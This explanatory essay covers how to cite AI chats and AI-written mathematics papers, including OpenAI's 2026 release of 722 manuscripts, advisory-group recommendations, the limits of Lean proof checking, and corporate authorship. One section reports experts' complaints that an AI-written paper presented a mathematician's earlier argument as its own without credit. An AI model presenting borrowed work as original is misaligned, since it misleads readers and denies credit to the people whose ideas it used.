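The author should be the company, not the tool. This mistake is easy to make when copying from another style, since a Chicago note and the Canadian legal format both correctly begin with the tool. "May 4 version" follows the old 2023 format, and it is also wrong here, because 4 May is the date of the chat and Larkspur's version is 4.2. The link doesn't lead to the answer.

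A link to a tool's home page is correct in a general reference to the tool but wrong in a reference to a chat that the author could have shared. Texas Christian University's *Generative AI References in APA Style* (2026) gives a "Specific AI Chat" example about Shelley's poem "Ozymandias". The example has the full date and the new description, "Generative AI chat", but it links to ChatGPT's home page and uses the prompt as the title. The handout lists APA's 2025 guidance among its references, so a student would have little reason to doubt the example.

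Texas Christian University's MLA handout, *Generative AI Documentation in MLA Style* (2026), also gives ChatGPT's general address, although it cites the revised MLA guidance and names the model as that guidance recommends. MLA allows a general address only for tools without share links, and its own examples link to shared ChatGPT conversations.

Other library guides are out of date. The University of Valley Forge's guide still gives APA's 2023 reasoning and the older MLA format. UBC Library's page combines APA's 2025 rules with MLA's 2023 rules. It also advises, in general, treating AI material as something like a personal communication, but explains further down that APA rejects this.

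New York Medical College tells students that AMA hasn't issued guidance on AI, although the AMA manual now has a section on it. The college's interim advice to keep chats out of the reference list is right, but its in-text formula omits the version and manufacturer, which AMA requires.

A guide can also misreport the edition it names. Brandeis Library says that the 18th edition of Chicago recommends against citing AI in footnotes and endnotes, and then offers two sample notes as a "less formal" alternative, but the manual's own examples include notes. The library also warns that ChatGPT's links work only with the user's login. Chicago gave that explanation in 2023, but it is no longer true of share links.

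Before copying a template, a writer should check the date of the guidance it follows. The APA guidance is dated 9 September 2025 and the MLA guidance 13 August 2025. A recent date on the guide itself is weak evidence that its template is current, as the handouts from Texas Christian University show, so the writer should also compare its example with the style's own page. Asking a chatbot to format the reference is riskier, because the old templates remain on many websites and a model may well reproduce one with the new date filled in.

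## Citing papers and proofs written by AI

None of these templates fits a mathematics paper written entirely by an AI and published by a company with a title, a date and a bibliography. Other mathematicians may need its theorem in their own work, and if they don't cite the paper, readers can't see what their results depend on. Such papers are therefore the hardest case for anyone who wants to ban AI outputs as sources altogether.

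### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model it had begun training in late August had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Two weeks later, with the model still unreleased, OpenAI published 722 of its manuscripts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

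The papers are on GitHub. Each has a citation block that other authors can copy, and OpenAI has promised to keep every earlier version public. Many of the results also have a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

But some of the results don't have formal proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release published on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI says it will fix any issues quickly. Until it does, two papers from the same repository can deserve very different amounts of trust, so an author who cites one should say whether it has a formal proof.

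She should also check how the paper came about. A person edited the write-up of one result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable. Calling that paper "AI-generated" without mentioning the editing would be slightly wrong.

### What the advisory group asked for

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about joining an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid and can't make decisions for any company.

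AGMAI surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. The paper begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It then separates papers that some mathematician fully understands from papers that nobody understands yet. It recommends that a mathematician who understands a paper post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. For papers that nobody understands yet, the group drew up new rules. The table compares the rules most relevant to citation with what OpenAI did.

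| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it looks for a community host |
| Give each paper a persistent, citable identifier | A citation block for each paper |
| Record later changes | Earlier versions stay public |
| Name the model | "Internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts | Not among the details listed in the announcement |
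| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
| Give the time and cost of computation | Estimates in units of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state what remains | Lean proofs for many results, with more to follow |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on attempted problems |
| Cite the papers that introduced the ideas | Bibliographies, with a promise of better citations in future releases |

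For someone citing a paper, the most serious gap is in the first row. OpenAI's repository has a history file, and GitHub records changes automatically, but the owner can rewrite that record or delete the repository. OpenAI probably won't, but a mathematician in 2040 shouldn't have to depend on the goodwill of a company that may have been sold or reorganised by then. A citation block solves this only if it contains an identifier like a DOI, because ordinary GitHub addresses break when the owner moves a folder.

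The missing prompts matter much less, because a reader can check a proof without knowing what anyone typed to get it, just as she can check a human's proof without knowing how he found it. She would want the prompts if she were studying how the model works or how much help it had.

OpenAI also rejected the group's opening request. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes the company's defence that testing internal models on mathematics helps it develop tools for the field. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objects to the whole enterprise, calling the release "a demonstration of power" and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

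They may be right about how OpenAI should behave. But if a mathematician's theorem depends on one of the papers and she doesn't cite it, she misleads her readers without harming OpenAI. A reference records that her work depends on the paper, and she can criticise the publisher in the next sentence.

### What a Lean check establishes

One of the October papers, "The Unique Games Theorem", proves a conjecture by Subhash Khot about a kind of puzzle with many variables and rules. Each rule links two variables and matches each value of one with exactly one value of the other. In some puzzles a solver can satisfy nearly all the rules at once, and in others hardly any. Khot conjectured that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for doing it would yield fast methods for a huge class of other difficult problems.

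The repository has a Lean formalization for this family of results. In general, checking such a proof works like this:

1. A person or a model writes the theorem as a statement in Lean, with a definition of every term that Lean's library doesn't already supply.
2. They write the proof in Lean too, in far more detail than a journal would print.
3. Lean's kernel, a small program that applies the rules of logic, checks that every step follows. If one doesn't, the proof fails.
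4. The reader asks Lean for a list of the axioms behind the proof. Most proofs need only three standard ones. If the writer left a gap, marked with the word "sorry", it shows up in this list.
5. A second program can repeat the check, in case the first has a bug.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* goes through these points for an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026. Those proofs used only the three standard axioms. The word "sorry" did appear in the files, which might alarm anyone who searched for it, but only in a folder of challenges for Comparator, a program that rechecks proofs. A challenge states a theorem and leaves the proof blank, so the word belongs there.

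If a proof passes Lean's check, the formal statement follows from the axioms. The kernel could have a bug that a second checker also misses, but this is a much smaller worry than a tired referee missing an error. Lean can't establish that the formal statement means the same thing as the claim in the paper.

A formal proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement. The Zulip Chat Archive, a record of discussions among Lean users, contains an example. In 2022, OpenAI published a formal proof of a school-level algebra problem. A reader noticed that one line of the formal statement gave a formula for the function f when it should have been for g. Someone from the project agreed that the mistake had made the problem much easier, but added that the proof was still valid for the statement as written. Student contractors had typed up the statements and had made mistakes before.

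A single wrong letter can do even more damage. Suppose a statement assumes that a and b are different numbers and that f(x) = ax + b, but a typo makes it also assume that f(x) = bx + a. Setting x to 0 gives a = b, which contradicts the first assumption. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that a + b is 0, 17, or any other number.

The Unique Games paper could contain a subtler error. Its theorem is that a fast procedure can turn any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into one of these puzzles, so that solvable instances become puzzles of the first kind and unsolvable ones become puzzles of the second. "Fast" here means polynomial time, which someone had to define in Lean. If that definition accidentally allowed slow procedures, the theorem would be trivial, because the procedure could solve the 3SAT problem by trying every possibility and then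 output one of two puzzles prepared in advance. Lean would accept the proof, but the formal theorem would establish almost nothing about hardness.

Somebody who understands both Lean and the subject has to read the formal statement and the definitions it relies on, and compare them with the theorem in the paper. She should also look for anything the formal proof assumes without proving. AGMAI allows for proofs that are formal except for standard results the field already accepts. That is reasonable, but an author who cites such a proof should say that it is not fully formal.

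Comparing a paper's formal statements with its text is much less work than refereeing it. noze points out that a file for the August release listed twelve main results with the exact name and location of each formal statement, so a reader could compare twelve statements with the text instead of checking 249 pages. The same file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review hadn't begun.

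A Lean check also covers less of a paper than readers may assume. The English version can contain a muddled argument even if the theorem is true and the formal proof is sound. A mathematician who wants to borrow a lemma from page 12 needs to find that lemma in the formal file or check it herself. Fortnow's catalogue puts its Lean badge on whole families of papers, and the Unique Games family includes papers on other problems, such as Max-Cut and Vertex Cover. The badge alone doesn't show which papers in the family the formal proofs cover.

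### Choosing the successes from 4,000 attempts

OpenAI's 4,000 problems might seem to raise the same worry as a student who keeps asking a chatbot until she likes the answer.

A formal proof that passes the check on the 4,000th attempt is as good as one that passes on the first, because the check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof.

For the papers without formal proofs, the number of attempts matters, because a reviewing process that works well on a single submission can still pass many faulty proofs when a company submits thousands. Suppose a model produces correct proofs for 350 of 4,000 problems and plausible but faulty proofs for the other 3,650. If a reviewer passes all the correct proofs and catches 99% of the faulty ones, about 37 faulty proofs still get through, making up nearly a tenth of what the company publishes. In practice, a model may often report that it failed,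 which would leave fewer faulty proofs to catch.

The real success rate isn't simply 372 divided by 4,000, since a family can contain solutions to several problems.

### Whether checking can replace an accountable author

If a model can't be held responsible for its output, readers need another reason to believe it, and a Lean check is a better reason than most human authors can offer. A mathematician who cites a colleague's long proof without reading it relies on the care of the colleague and the referee. If she has run the formal proof and checked that its statement matches the paper's, she can accept the theorem without relying on OpenAI or anyone else.

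So checking can replace an accountable author as a guarantee that a theorem is true, but it can't replace everything else an author does. AGMAI describes a long-standing norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Authors also give seminars and answer questions from colleagues. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, argues that a proof can be formally correct without being mathematics that people can understand, teach or reuse. Trombetti suggests recording separately who generated a result, who verified it and who made it readable.

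That suggestion would help with citations too. A mathematician who needs only the theorem can cite the AI-written paper and the formal file. If she learned the argument from someone's five-page explanation, she should cite the explanation as well, because she relied on that person's work.

When there is no formal proof, named people can partly vouch for a result. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI privately asked Gowers, Daniel Litt, Will Sawin and other mathematicians to verify the proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. An author who cites that proof can say who checked it, which tells readers more than OpenAI's name does. There aren't enough such people to check hundreds of papers at once.

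None of this carries over to history or medicine. A formal proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, apart from the meaning of the statement, but a history article relies on evidence outside the text. The date on which Fleming noticed the mould can't be deduced from axioms, so someone has to have looked at the notebook. Software could confirm that a set of dated documents is consistent, but not that the documents exist or that anyone transcribed them correctly.

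Similarly, in a drug trial, a program can check the calculated difference in death rates between two groups of 200 patients, but it can't verify that the 400 patients existed. For that, readers depend on people who were in the hospital, and on an institution that can demand their records if something looks wrong. An AI-written medical paper could have a DOI, a tidy bibliography and correct statistics, but nobody readers could ask about the patients.

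### Naming a company as the author

OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as its author. In *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow discusses whether that is right. When the blog credited the people who prompted the model and checked the proof, an OpenAI researcher objected that the whole company had contributed. Fortnow accepts this for the unit distance paper and compares it to the paper that verified the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line but also lists nearly 3,000 people at the end. Fortnow thinks OpenAI should likewise list everyone who worked on the model if it publishes the proof formally, and name at least one corresponding author to deal with legal matters such as copyright.

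A corporate author makes more sense here than in APA's template for a chat, because OpenAI chose to publish the paper, put its name on it and offered to correct it. The case is weaker for the October papers, because their publisher warns that some of its papers may contain errors but doesn't specify which, so it vouches less for each one.

Fortnow would treat a released model differently. If an outsider uses one to solve an open problem, even with a single prompt, the model is a tool. The outsider should disclose what the model did but needn't add OpenAI as an author. This distinction makes more sense if authorship is about responsibility than if it rewards whoever did the thinking. The model did just as much in both cases, but a company can't answer for every proof its customers publish.

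The rule still leaves awkward cases. Fortnow imagines a professor who writes a paper by email with a student and then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT. The student should lose authorship, but it would feel strange for the professor to claim sole credit.

Someone citing a finished paper should copy the byline as it stands and mention the AI's role in a description or a note. She doesn't have to decide who deserves credit, and if she puts the model's name in the author position because she thinks it does, readers will have trouble finding the paper.

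### Ideas that the model took from other people

In August 2026, OpenAI released a paper of nearly 250 pages containing ten results by a model called Astra. Two of the results soon drew complaints, which Scientific American reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

One result in an OpenAI paper improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper Miller had written with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller called this deliberate and systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

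The other result showed that there is a group (a kind of algebraic structure) that simpler groups can't approximate in a particular way. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the paper, but he objected to the press release, which said there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. OpenAI later corrected this claim.

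The headline combines two complaints that need different remedies. Miller's requires a citation in the paper, while Fournier-Facio's required a more honest announcement. The article gives better evidence for Miller's claim about the missing credit than for the one about motive, since a model can reproduce an argument that nobody at the company recognises. That is still a poor excuse, because the company can afford to have someone search the literature.

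OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It also planned small updates to the paper. Taking responsibility for correctness doesn't address Miller's objection, since Miller hadn't said the proof was wrong.

Lean doesn't check attribution, so a paper's formal proof would still pass if someone deleted every reference from the paper. The Leiden Declaration, which a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and historians released in June, arose partly from worries about missing attribution. Sloman (2026) writes in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that models regurgitate human ideas, often without attribution.

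AGMAI says a company should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. In *Cited by AGI*, DePue counts 16,576 references across the October manuscripts, or about 23 per manuscript, to works by 9,399 people. Khot's work is cited in 13 manuscripts. These counts don't measure whether the manuscripts credit the right person for the decisive step, which only someone who knows the field can judge.

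An author who cites an AI-written theorem should therefore look for the origin of any idea she uses. She cites OpenAI's paper if she needs the new estimate for packing balls, and if she borrows the argument behind it, she also cites the 2016 paper, whether or not OpenAI did.

### Journals and preprint servers

Suppose a computer scientist has written an article for *Science*, which doesn't let authors cite sources written by AI tools. Her main result holds only if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. A year earlier she would have written "assuming the conjecture", as everyone did. An AI tool has since written a proof of the conjecture, but she can't include it in her reference list.

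She could keep the old wording. Her theorem would still be correct, but she would be telling readers that a settled question is still open. She could remove the assumption and cite nothing, which would be worse. Or she could wait until a human mathematician publishes an account of the proof and cite that. This might satisfy the editors, and the account might be easier to read, but citing it would credit the proof to the wrong source, and the account would itself have to cite the AI-written paper.

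The rule makes sense for a chatbot's claim about penicillin, which usually has a better source, but for a new theorem, the AI-written paper is the original source. An exception for proofs that readers can check by machine would keep most of the rule's benefits. Until *Science* makes one, she should send the editor the reference with its formal proof and ask whether she can cite it. If the editor says no, she can try to name the proof in the text and say where to find it.

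The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, which host papers in biology and medicine, require every author to be a verifiable human. openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) explains that authors must also be affiliated with an organization that the servers can contact about alleged fraud. These requirements rule out a paper with only a model or a company in the byline. They suit fields in which readers can't check from the text whether an experiment took place.

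arXiv has decided to cap the number of submissions from each individual, as Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports. A cap limits volume and doesn't distinguish a good AI-written proof from a bad one. It could also make arXiv an awkward home for 722 papers at once.

Trombetti's ProofForum lets people comment on AI-generated proofs, find gaps and repair them. Trombetti has posted solutions there to problems in group theory without checking every detail, partly to see how others respond. An author who cites a paper on ProofForum should treat it as a claim that people are still examining, and say so. A registry called Palomar records mathematics that Lean has verified. An entry there means that a formal proof exists, but the author still has to check that the formal statement matches the one she is citing.

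### A reference to an AI-written proof

The computer scientist can cite "The Unique Games Theorem" in a modified APA style, if her journal allows it:

> OpenAI. (2026, September 23). *The Unique Games Theorem* [AI-generated manuscript, unreleased internal model]. GitHub, openai/math, family 102, commit ID. URL  
> Formal proof: Lean, documentation file 102.md, same commit.  
> Verification status on 7 October 2026: A Lean formalization is listed for the family. NAME compared the formal statement with the paper's theorem on DATE.

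The author and title in a citation should match the paper's own citation block. If the block gives a DOI, the citation should use that instead of the URL.

The date identifies the version of the paper, and the commit ID identifies a snapshot of the whole repository. She needs both because the paper and the formal proof are separate files, and OpenAI could revise one without the other. The links in Fortnow's catalogue lead to the repository's current contents. She can copy a permanent link to the snapshot on GitHub instead, and she should save a copy of both files in case the repository disappears.

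The documentation file should lead her to the formal theorem, and she can then add its exact name to the entry. Authors will be most tempted to leave out the last line. If she hasn't compared the statements and doesn't know of anyone who has, she should write "formal statement not compared with the paper" there, so that a reader can make the comparison.

Most journals won't print three lines of notes in a reference list. In that case, the first part goes in the list and the rest in a footnote or the text:

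> The Unique Games Conjecture is now a theorem (OpenAI, 2026). We ran the accompanying Lean proof and compared its statement with Khot's conjecture.

She should write the second sentence only if she has done both. She should also cite Khot's original paper, since he proposed the conjecture and OpenAI's reference doesn't credit him for it. If OpenAI revises the paper before her article appears, she has to check that the theorem she needs hasn't changed, and then update the date, the commit ID and the verification status together.
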